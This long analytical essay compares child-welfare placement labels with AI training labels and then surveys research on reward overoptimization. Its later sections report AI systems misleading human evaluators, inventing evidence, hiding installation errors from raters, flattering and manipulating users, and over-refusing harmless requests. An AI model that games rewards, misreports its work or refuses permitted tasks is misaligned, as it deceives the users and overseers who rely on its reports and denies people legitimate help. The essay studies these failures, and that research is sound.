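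Wang and colleagues also distinguish these systems from models that imitate past human judgements, which they say inherit all the limitations of those judgements except inconsistency. Placement belongs partly in both categories because it is a future event that a court decides. A tool trained on it therefore has a weaker claim to objectivity than one that predicts a physical outcome, such as whether a tumour will grow.

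They conclude that developers should have to justify a tool before an agency uses it, rather than critics having to prove that it does harm. Some governments have already dropped such tools. Wang and colleagues report that Oregon withdrew its screening tool after public criticism of racial bias in Allegheny's, although StateScoop still counted Oregon among the adopters in 2025. Problems with Allegheny's tool are only indirect evidence about Oregon's. According to The Markup, California abandoned a three-year pilot of its own tool, and a state report concluded that the tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias. In Britain, where the government is supporting local authorities' use of AI, *Predictive AI in children's social care*, by the family barrister Baljinder Bath, calls for a pause.

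The best argument against rejecting a model is that it leaves decisions with the same institutions that produced the model's labels. Screeners' and investigators' decisions produced Michigan's racial gap in placements, and Defector, which strongly opposes New York's algorithms, notes that the city's disparities existed before them. Erin Dalton, who used to run Allegheny County's human services department, has argued that workers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The racial gap in screening narrowed in Allegheny County after the tool was introduced, and injuries fell in the Colorado trial when workers could see a score.

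This reply shows that an agency doesn't become neutral by dropping its model, but it doesn't show that the agency needs one. Wang and colleagues cite research in which simple formulas that people can calculate by hand were about as accurate as machine learning. A formula fitted to placements would have the same label problem, but a parent's lawyer could at least check the calculation.

A model's mistakes can affect every family in a county, while a harsh investigator affects only the families on one caseload. But a model is easier to correct: the health-care manufacturer removed most of a measured bias by changing one label. The proof required should therefore depend on how using the score could affect a family. An agency that cannot compare its scores with hospital or death records has a weak case for using the scores to trigger investigations, but it might reasonably use them to offer help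 that parents can refuse.

An agency can also try to improve the decisions themselves. Illinois DCFS, which dropped Rapid Safety Feedback, has run a pilot under a 2022 state law to make removal decisions less biased and reduce the over-representation of Black children in out-of-home care. If a reform like this works, it will also improve the placement records that a future developer might use as labels.

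## What preference and reward labels record

A company that trains a chat system on people's judgements can trace its labels the way an auditor traces a placement record. It has to write down what it wants to know, then find out who decided each label, under whose rules and with what information. There are usually several kinds of label. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists five questions behind the company's reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. No single judge is well placed to answer all five questions.

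| Label | Who decides | Under whose rules | What they can see | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparison of responses** | A paid rater | The company's guidelines, and the rater's own judgement where those run out | The request and the responses, but not the user or what happened next | The more helpful, truthful and harmless response |
| **Grade against a policy** | Another AI model | The company's policy | The policy, the request and the response | A response that follows the policy and is therefore safe |
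| **Thumbs-up or heart** | The user | None | The response and their own situation, but often not whether the answer is true | A satisfied user |
| **Moderation flag or account ban** | A reviewer or an automated filter | The company's usage policy | The messages under review, but seldom the person's real purpose | Harmful use |
| **Code that passes tests** | Whoever wrote the tests | The project's requirements, as the tests express them | Only the behaviour that the tests check | Code that works |
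| **Code that a maintainer merges** | The person who looks after the project | The project's standards and plans | The change, the discussion and usually the test results | Code worth keeping |

### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each response a number, r, which developers then have to connect to the raters' choices. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out the formula that developers commonly assume, the Bradley-Terry model:

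P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Here exp is the exponential function. The probability is 50% if the two responses have equal scores and 80% if a scores 1.39 more than b. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Only the difference between the two responses' scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A comparison therefore doesn't show whether either response is safe. A rater who picks the less dangerous of two dangerous responses produces the same label as one who picks the better of two good responses.

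The formula also has no term for the rater's reason. Suppose a company tells its raters to prefer health answers that advise the user to see a doctor. When two answers differ only in this advice, the raters choose the one that includes it 80% of the time. The model fits this with a score difference of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 80/20. In a second set of pairs, one answer gives the correct dose of a painkiller and the other a dangerous one. Checking a dose is harder than checking whether an answer advises seeing a doctor, so the raters choose the correct answer only 70% of the time, which gives a score difference of 0.85.

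If the two effects simply add up, an answer with the dangerous dose and advice to see a doctor scores 0.54 higher than one with the correct dose and no advice, and the model predicts that raters would prefer the dangerous answer 63% of the time. The company's rule affects the scores more than the real difference in harm does because raters apply the rule more reliably. The raters' choices, and therefore the scores, could be the same if advising people to see a doctor really did prevent more injuries than correcting the dose.

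Preference labels also cause problems when raters follow different rules. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building preference datasets, reports that when the developers mixed pairs with opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting.

### Paid raters and their guidelines

The best public record of a company's instructions to its raters is an old paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, with a rough threshold of 75% agreement on each. The researchers' views of a good answer could therefore influence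 the labels through the choice of contractors, before labelling began.

For each request, a rater ranked four to nine responses. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons, so one person's misreading of one request could produce dozens of wrong comparisons. Raters could declare a tie, but the developers dropped ties from the training data.

While collecting the training labels, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Suppose a user asks for an advertisement saying that a herbal tea cures diabetes, and a rater must choose between a persuasive advertisement and a response that explains the claim is false and offers to write something accurate. A rater following the training instructions would probably choose the advertisement, a rater following the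 evaluation instructions would choose the other response, and neither would be making a mistake. Similarly, when a state raises its standard of proof for substantiation, the same facts can produce a different label.

The evaluation guidelines tell raters to prefer the more helpful of two responses if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, raters should consider which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. The guidelines note that these trade-offs can be difficult and tell raters to "use your best judgment".

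Anthropic left more to its raters. In a passage that Buyl and colleagues quote, the company says it largely let crowdworkers define "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" by their own intuitions, hoping that a large and varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. Both companies may work very differently now, but any guideline short enough for a rater to remember will leave some cases open.

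### How raters use their discretion

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) compares a rater's work to legal interpretation. The rater has to understand the request, decide which principles apply, settle any conflict between them and then choose a response. The preference label records only the choice, normally with no reasons attached, so a later auditor can't tell which principle the rater put first. By contrast, a judge who orders a child's removal usually has to give reasons, and the parents can appeal.

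Buyl and colleagues tried to recover this from the choices. They took two public datasets in which people had compared responses for safety: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and PKU-SafeRLHF. They asked GPT-4o which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty, respecting human rights and being helpful. GPT-4o could also answer that neither did.

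The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured one response over the other, or at least one did and none favoured the other response. The researchers call the second case a consensus. When there was a consensus, the human raters chose against it in 28.9% of the Anthropic pairs and 14.4% of the PKU pairs, and the researchers call these choices arbitrary.

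That word is too strong for what the study measured. The 21 principles came from a separate project, and the raters had not received them as instructions. Someone who chose the "wrong" response may have had a good reason that was not on the list. The raters also generally had to choose a response even if they saw little difference between the two, while the AI models in the study could decline to choose.

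GPT-4o's judgement is the other weak point, as the researchers acknowledge. When they tested GPT-4o as a rater, it disagreed with the consensus in fewer than 1% of pairs, as expected, since the consensus was its own. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the consensus in 9.3% of the Anthropic pairs, and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. If other capable models disagree with GPT-4o this often, some of the human raters' 28.9% disagreement with the consensus probably reflects GPT-4o's reading of the principles rather than carelessness.

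When principles conflicted, raters in the Anthropic data most often sided with those against conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. Principles favoring helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom. This fits the raters' task, which was to identify the less harmful response. A developer who used these labels as a general measure of quality would be training on priorities that the raters adopted for that one task.

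Reward models seem to learn some of this discretion. Those that Buyl and colleagues trained on the Anthropic comparisons went against the consensus in about 22% of pairs, fairly close to the human rate. These may not be the same pairs in which the raters did so, but the models' order of priorities was also much closer to the raters' than that of GPT-4o, Claude or DeepSeek.

### When the same rater gives different answers

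Michigan's rotation of investigators lets researchers compare workers who handle similar families. With preference labels, researchers can also give one person the same item twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chat responses, one rater saw three exchanges in which a user said hello and the system offered to help, and scored the response 10, 50 and 100. The researchers argue that many people have no real preference about such an exchange but give a number because the task requires one.

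The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). One hundred people used their own values to rate the same 150 requests from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They rated the requests rather than an AI system's responses, so these are harm ratings, not preference labels.

This dataset includes three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent but worded differently. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version. But the average score for this pair also fell, from about 80 to 65. The first version explicitly mentions ignoring alarms, so many raters may have seen a real difference. In the other two pairs, the averages were almost identical, but 5% and 22% of raters still changed their scores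 by more than 30 points.

In the study, removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or harm to children. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance of randomly chosen sets of that rater's scores. They called raters above the median on this ratio inconsistent. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted the request as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

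The appendix reports smaller numbers. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 of 150 requests (11.3%), and panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11. The headline figure seems to combine the two counts, which total 28 of 150 (18.7%). If so, removing the inconsistent raters changed about one verdict in nine, rather than nearly one in five.

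It is also unclear whether the removed raters were worse. Suppose one request asks how to recognize signs of self-harm in a friend, and another asks how to hide self-harm from a doctor. A rater who scores them 5 and 90 may look inconsistent because the scores vary so much within one theme, but that rater has paid attention to what each person is asking. A rater who scores them 85 and 90 may be reacting to the topic. Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and serious requests, so this could easily happen. It could also explain why the "inconsistent" raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, since a rater who treats every request on a frightening topic as dangerous will have a high average and little variance within the theme.

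Some reversals are unavoidable with panels of five. If 55% of all raters would score a request above 50, a random panel of five will call it harmful only about 59% of the time. The dataset contains many such requests, because Li and colleagues aimed to make almost two-thirds of the dataset borderline. The result is good evidence that the label on a borderline request depends on who is on the panel, but weaker evidence that dropping some raters would bring the label closer to real harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping raters would improve a reward model.

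In Li and colleagues' analysis, harm scores depended much more on what a request asked for than on who rated it. Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in scores, while raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Raters who had experienced more online abuse gave higher scores, and those who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones.

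Working conditions might also affect the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters who spend long periods on stressful or distressing work may begin to prefer different responses, such as those that offer immediate emotional reassurance. They write the score as r(x, y | s), where x is the request, y the response and s the rater's state. The reward model then learns from an average over the raters' states.

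For example, rested raters might prefer a plain answer to an effusive one 60% of the time, and exhausted raters only 30%. If each group supplies half the labels, the plain answer wins 45% of comparisons, so the reward model gives the effusive answer the higher score. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't change the result. If mood instead shifted raters' choices at random around a stable preference, a larger sample would mostly average out the effect.

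Raters' workload and what they have just read may affect which response they choose, but this is still a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, with less about people who compare ordinary responses. The datasets usually contain the request, the responses and the choice, often a time and sometimes a rater's identity number. They seldom show how long the rater had been working or what they had read beforehand. The hypothesis is plausible, given that caseload pressure predicts child-protection substantiation rates in American counties, but child-protection workers have a very different job from raters.

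### Models that grade against a policy

A company can replace the rater with another AI model and give it the policy to apply. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how reliably models apply such a policy. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, an employee about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. Five OpenAI models answered samples of these requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the full Model Spec and graded the answers as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

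Each pair of graders agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same rules. A grader who stressed following the user's instructions might accept the promise to the board, while one who stressed honesty might reject it.

How a company combines the grades can matter even more. Among the requests that the OpenAI models answered most differently, all five models failed on 9.7% if a failure required a majority of the graders, and on 49.4% if one grader's objection was enough. Neither rule is obviously right, so someone at the company has to choose one, which changes a large share of the labels even though the responses stay the same.

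A passing grade can also hide important differences between answers. Zhang and colleagues found requests that models answered in very different ways, with graders passing all the answers. A model can't learn which of those answers is best from labels that only distinguish compliant from non-compliant responses.

These requests were meant to be difficult, so graders would probably agree more on everyday ones. The graders were also models from 2025, and newer ones may read a policy more carefully. But more careful reading would not resolve a real conflict between two rules. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of a method for an earlier constitution, in which the model drew one principle at a time to judge which response was better. Two conflicting principles could then produce opposite labels for the same pair, depending on which one was drawn.

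Comparing one model's labels with another's can identify pairs worth checking, but it doesn't show which label is right. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, often disagreed with the scores of a separate reward model, which was also trained on someone's judgements.

### Users who press a button

Users know what they wanted, while a paid rater has to guess. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on the heart emoji that users can add to its chatbot's responses. The researchers had compared several signals and found that hearts had the strongest positive link with whether new users were still active in their second week. The label stands for satisfaction, but Meta chose it partly because it predicted that users would come back.

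Users added a heart to about one message in a thousand. All other messages counted as negative examples, whether the user disliked the answer, loved it but closed the app, or didn't know the button existed. Similarly, a family that nobody reports has a negative placement label whatever happens at home. The developers raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% in Meta's training set of a million examples. This gives the model more positive examples, but it doesn't show what users who left no heart thought.

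Hearts were also more common in personal writing, recommendations and chats in which people bonded with the AI system, and users often added one when saying goodbye. A model trained on hearts may learn to recognize warm farewells as much as useful answers. Han and colleagues found that such a model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. Filtering these cases out of the training data helped only a little, so the developers relied on a separate safety model, trained on expert raters' comparisons, to counter the effect.

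OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help teach its models how to apply the principles in the Model Spec. Most people who rate an answer have probably never read the Model Spec, and their ratings record whether they liked the answer. OpenAI later acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

### Moderation, bans and code

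An account ban, much like a substantiated report, results from a series of steps. A filter or complaint must flag a conversation, a reviewer must find that it broke the usage policy, and the company must decide that the violation deserves a ban rather than a warning. Each step can depend on staffing, the wording of the policy and which languages the reviewers speak.

The wording of the question also affects such labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up four simple codes for clothing, school meals, pets in flats and online comments. For each code they had 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people labelled each item in each of two ways. One group, without seeing any rule, said whether certain features were present, such as a large dog. The researchers counted a violation if at least one forbidden feature was present. The other group read the rule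 and said whether the item broke it.

People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly, by an average of 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. One explanation is that people hesitate to accuse someone of breaking a rule even when they would acknowledge the facts. A company that tags posts for insults and then treats every insult as a violation would therefore record more violations than if it asked people to apply the rule themselves.

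The effect was modest for online comments, the closest of the four to a chat system. Only 3.5% of individual comments showed a statistically significant difference between the two groups, or about 10% when the first group knew that the question was whether the comments were respectful. The labellers were online workers applying invented rules, so trained moderators might behave differently. Neither group judged whether a comment had hurt anyone, so the study shows that two ways of recording a violation give different results, but not which is closer to harm.

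Labels for computer code depend on someone's judgement about what to test, though they look more objective because a machine can run the tests. If the tests for a program that splits restaurant bills use only amounts that divide evenly, a program that loses a cent on other bills will pass. If they also require an exact error message, a correct program with a clearer message will fail. Still, a test's result doesn't depend on how tired its author is, and anyone who finds a gap can write another test. *When Data is the Algorithm* also suggests that missing features and syntax errors make it easier to tell which of two programming answers is better.

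A merge is closer to a placement, because an expert with authority makes a consequential decision. The maintainer may notice problems that no test covers, such as code that nobody else can understand. But they can also reject good code because they don't want the feature in the project, or because someone else's version arrived first. A model trained on merges would learn those preferences along with what makes code work.

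### How far the comparison with child welfare goes

Researchers have shown that raters depart from written principles, that people score similar requests differently, and that AI graders read the same policy in different ways. None of the studies of AI labels described here compared the labels with harm outside the conversation, as researchers in Pittsburgh and Los Angeles did with injuries and deaths. The idea that reward labels miss harm as placement does is therefore inferred from how people and models produce the labels, and it is more convincing for some labels than for others.

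The comparison with child protection is strongest when a policy-violation flag is used as the label for harm. In both cases, an institution decides under its own rules and records violations only in the cases it examines. Suppose technical terms trigger a filter, so reviewers read half of the conversations that contain them but only 5% of conversations that make the same requests in plain words. Even if harmful intent is equally common in both groups, a model trained on the bans would rate technical language as ten times as dangerous as plain language, just as the invented county's labels made one group look twice as dangerous as the other. These review rates are hypothetical, and how unevenly real companies review conversations would have to be measured.

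When a company closes an account, nobody learns whether the person would otherwise have hurt someone. Similarly, an investigation can prevent the removal that a model is supposed to predict. A refusal leaves a similar gap, because the person may give up or find the information elsewhere.

The comparison is weaker when approval is the goal. If someone asks for a funnier wedding toast, their opinion of the result is almost everything the developer wants to know. A paid rater's opinion is less reliable because the rater doesn't know the couple. Even the user's approval isn't enough when the answer has to be true. For example, a man with chest pain may much prefer reassurance to advice to call an ambulance.

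Companies can also collect many of their labels again, which a county can't do. By the time a second investigator visits a family, the first visit may have changed how the parents behave. Two stored responses stay the same, so a company can show them to 100 people, change the instructions and show them to 100 more. It can also label responses that it would never have released. The problem of selective labels is therefore much easier to fix in raters' comparisons than in placements. But repeating the work doesn't remove an error that all the raters share. If the guidelines tell all 100 raters to prefer answers that mention a doctor, their agreement is evidence only that they followed the guidelines. A company also can't recover the reactions of users who closed the app.

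Finally, comparing two responses doesn't change either of them. A dangerous dose is equally dangerous whichever response the rater prefers, so a developer who uses raters' comparisons doesn't have to work out what would have happened without the label. That was one of the hardest problems in Allegheny County. An account ban does affect the person banned, so a company that trains on its bans has to ask, as the county does, how much of the record its own actions produced.

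## What happens when a model is trained to score well on such labels

Families can do little to change the score a risk tool gives them. Parents in Pittsburgh don't see the score, and they can't change years of jail and agency records to lower it. A tool can affect its county's later records, but only slowly, through the investigations it prompts.

A reward affects a language model much more directly, because training makes high-scoring kinds of response more common. When the scores come from people's judgements, researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward model overrates some kind of response, training makes that kind more common too, even if it was rare at first and nobody intended it.

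### Three answers about chest pain

In an invented example, a man tells a chat system that his chest has hurt since the morning and asks whether it is just stress. The system gives one of three answers.

| Answer | How often the system gives it before training | Users who come to serious harm | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: Call an ambulance now** | 49% | 10 per 1,000 | 2 |
| **B: See a doctor next week if it still hurts** | 49% | 60 per 1,000 | 1 |
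| **C: A warm, detailed explanation of why it must be stress** | 2% | 200 per 1,000 | 3 |

Raters compared A with B many times and usually chose A, the safer answer. Only a few raters saw C, and they liked its kindness and detail. The reward model would still do well in an ordinary test, giving the safer answer the higher score in 92% of random pairs of different answers.

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n answers and shows the user the one with the highest score.

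| Answers written (n) | Average score | Users who see C | Users who come to serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.53 | 2% | 38 per 1,000 |
| **2** | 1.80 | 4% | 30 per 1,000 |
| **4** | 2.02 | 8% | 28 per 1,000 |
| **16** | 2.28 | 28% | 62 per 1,000 |
| **100** | 2.87 | 87% | 175 per 1,000 |

Harm falls at first because A replaces B, then rises because C replaces A. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who looked only at the score would choose the most dangerous setting. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the least acceptable of three responses has the highest reward, even though reward and acceptability are positively correlated before optimisation.

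### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on this pattern. Because human ratings would have cost too much, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

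They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the model's responses have moved from those it gave before. For best-of-n sampling, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.6 for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows:

R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they replaced βd with β log d.

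The gold model always marked the response it scored higher, so its labels contained no mistakes by its own standard. The experiment therefore measures how badly a reward model can copy those labels, not whether the labels match harm. In the chest-pain example, the raters also made a mistake of their own when they preferred C, and an experiment with a gold model can't include that kind of mistake.

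Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the reference and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted those judgements well. Penalising long answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

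But an imperfect reward does not always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring response does no damage. Placement errors that are equally common in every kind of family also don't harm a ranking. Optimisation does damage when errors favour particular responses that the model can learn to produce.

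### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained models on rewards meant to imitate human judgement, then had people assess the models' answers to 250 questions per task. The 35 evaluators of the reading task had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The ten students who checked the programs had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests.

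| | Reading, reward from task ratings | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rise in approval after training** | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| **Wrong answers accepted before training** | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| **Wrong answers accepted after training** | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three models. After training, the reading models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model's reward depended only on the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and its code was harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

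*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 critique published in ICLR Blogposts, found serious problems in the reading experiment. The reward models never saw the story. The model answering the questions saw only the first 482 tokens (pieces of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of these shortened stories contained too little information to answer the question. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by sounding convincing.

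The critics reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall. The missing text therefore explains much of the lack of progress, but other factors also affected the original result.

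Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. This is a reasonable defence of a poorly informed reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions also lacked the story. The critics tested only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study. They found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but did not rerun that experiment. The original study is still evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained under these conditions, though it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect.

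### When users reward agreement

The critics accept that training on users' reactions has led models to mislead people in practice. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who read 100 random conversations would see, on average, only two with such users.

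The best-known case in a real product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check. OpenAI also suspected that the system's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

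OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. The company had also tried the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. But ratings were also part of the training reward, so the trial could not reveal an error in the ratings, much as counting placements can't reveal an error in a tool trained on placement. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later said that this had been "the wrong call".

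OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night after the launch and began restoring the previous version on the Monday. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI had earlier said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This may help, since a man who followed bad advice about chest pain might be less pleased with it a month later. But it would still measure satisfaction, and it would leave out users who had died.

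*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a modest preference for agreement can have a large effect. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(βr), where r is its reward and β the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 100%. (This β is unrelated to the one in the formula for the gold score.) Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and these answers score one point more than corrections. Training raises that share to 40% when β is 1 and 65% when β is 2. If the agreeing answers score one point less, the share falls to 8% and 3% respectively.

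To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues collected questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on these questions and rarer on the others. An average over all questions would hide this difference.

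They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. They have not tested this, but if they are right, thumbs-up ratings would be riskier labels than comparisons by independent raters.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Even a careful rater can reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see all of the model's work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software while the rater reads only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log then contains no message about a program, the rater can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it.

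Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6 and no attempt 0. The installation works half the time, so leaving errors visible is worth 2.5 points on average and hiding them is worth 2. But a trusting rater who sees no installation and no error message may think there is a 90% chance that no attempt was made and only a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so score the result −0.6. To this rater, hiding errors seems worth 4.7 points on average, so training would favour hiding them. A suspicious rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90% would value hiding errors at 2.3 points, so training would favour leaving them visible.

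A rater's suspicion can cause a different problem. In a second example, the log normally shows nothing when an installation succeeds. If the rater assumes that no output means the assistant did nothing, training can favour a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to raters is not the best behaviour, a model trained to look best must show at least one of the two. They assume that the same events always produce the same log, and that raters choose between responses fairly consistently. Real raters' conflicting scores for similar requests suggest that they are less consistent, so the result applies to conditions more favourable than real ones.

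An investigator also sees only a small part of a family's life. A father who clears away empty bottles before a visit makes his home look safer than it is, which resembles deceptive inflation. A mother who misses paid work to attend every meeting with the agency may look cooperative but have less money for food, which resembles overjustification. The pressure on a language model is much greater. A family can try only a few approaches over a few visits, whereas training can compare huge numbers of responses and reinforce whatever scored well. An investigator can see more by arriving unannounced or talking to a teacher, and a developer can do something similar by checking the complete records for a sample of tasks.

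Another remedy is to account for what the raters saw and believed. In four small simulations where ordinary training failed, this led to the best behaviour in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. This approach requires knowing what raters believe, and even then, unlimited comparisons may not be enough to determine what they want.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler precaution for some cases, which is to give the reward model only the information the rater had. If the rater saw a clean log but the reward model also receives the hidden error, the reward model may learn to reward hidden errors. The reading experiment had the opposite mismatch, because the reward model lacked the story the evaluators could consult.

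### Learning the look of compliance

A model trained on labels for following a safety policy might learn what compliance usually looks like instead of how to avoid harm. Suppose the labels reward refusing violent requests, and most of those requests contain the word "kill". The model could earn a high reward in training by refusing any request that contains the word, and then refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program.

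Models do refuse harmless requests of this kind. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and rates of mistaken refusal across 32 leading models. To look for a cause in the training examples, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the openly harmful words from harmful requests and treated the remaining wording as a possible trigger for refusal. For example, removing the crime from "write a step-by-step guide to stealing a car" leaves "write a step-by-step guide to", which could also begin a request for a recipe. Inside the models, the harmless requests they refused were closer to these triggers than the harmless requests they answered. This is consistent with the wording causing the refusals but doesn't prove it.

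*Blind Refusal* also describes a problem that better detection of harmful wording would not solve. Models refused to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority. A label recording that these requests involve breaking a rule would be correct, but it would be a poor label for harm, just as a correctly recorded removal can be a poor label for abuse.

If labels that allow only refusal or full compliance cause some of these mistakes, changing the labels should help. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe responses according to their severity and credits helpful answers, including safe partial ones. In controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3, models trained this way were more helpful, and their remaining failures were less severe. The controlled experiments are better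 evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

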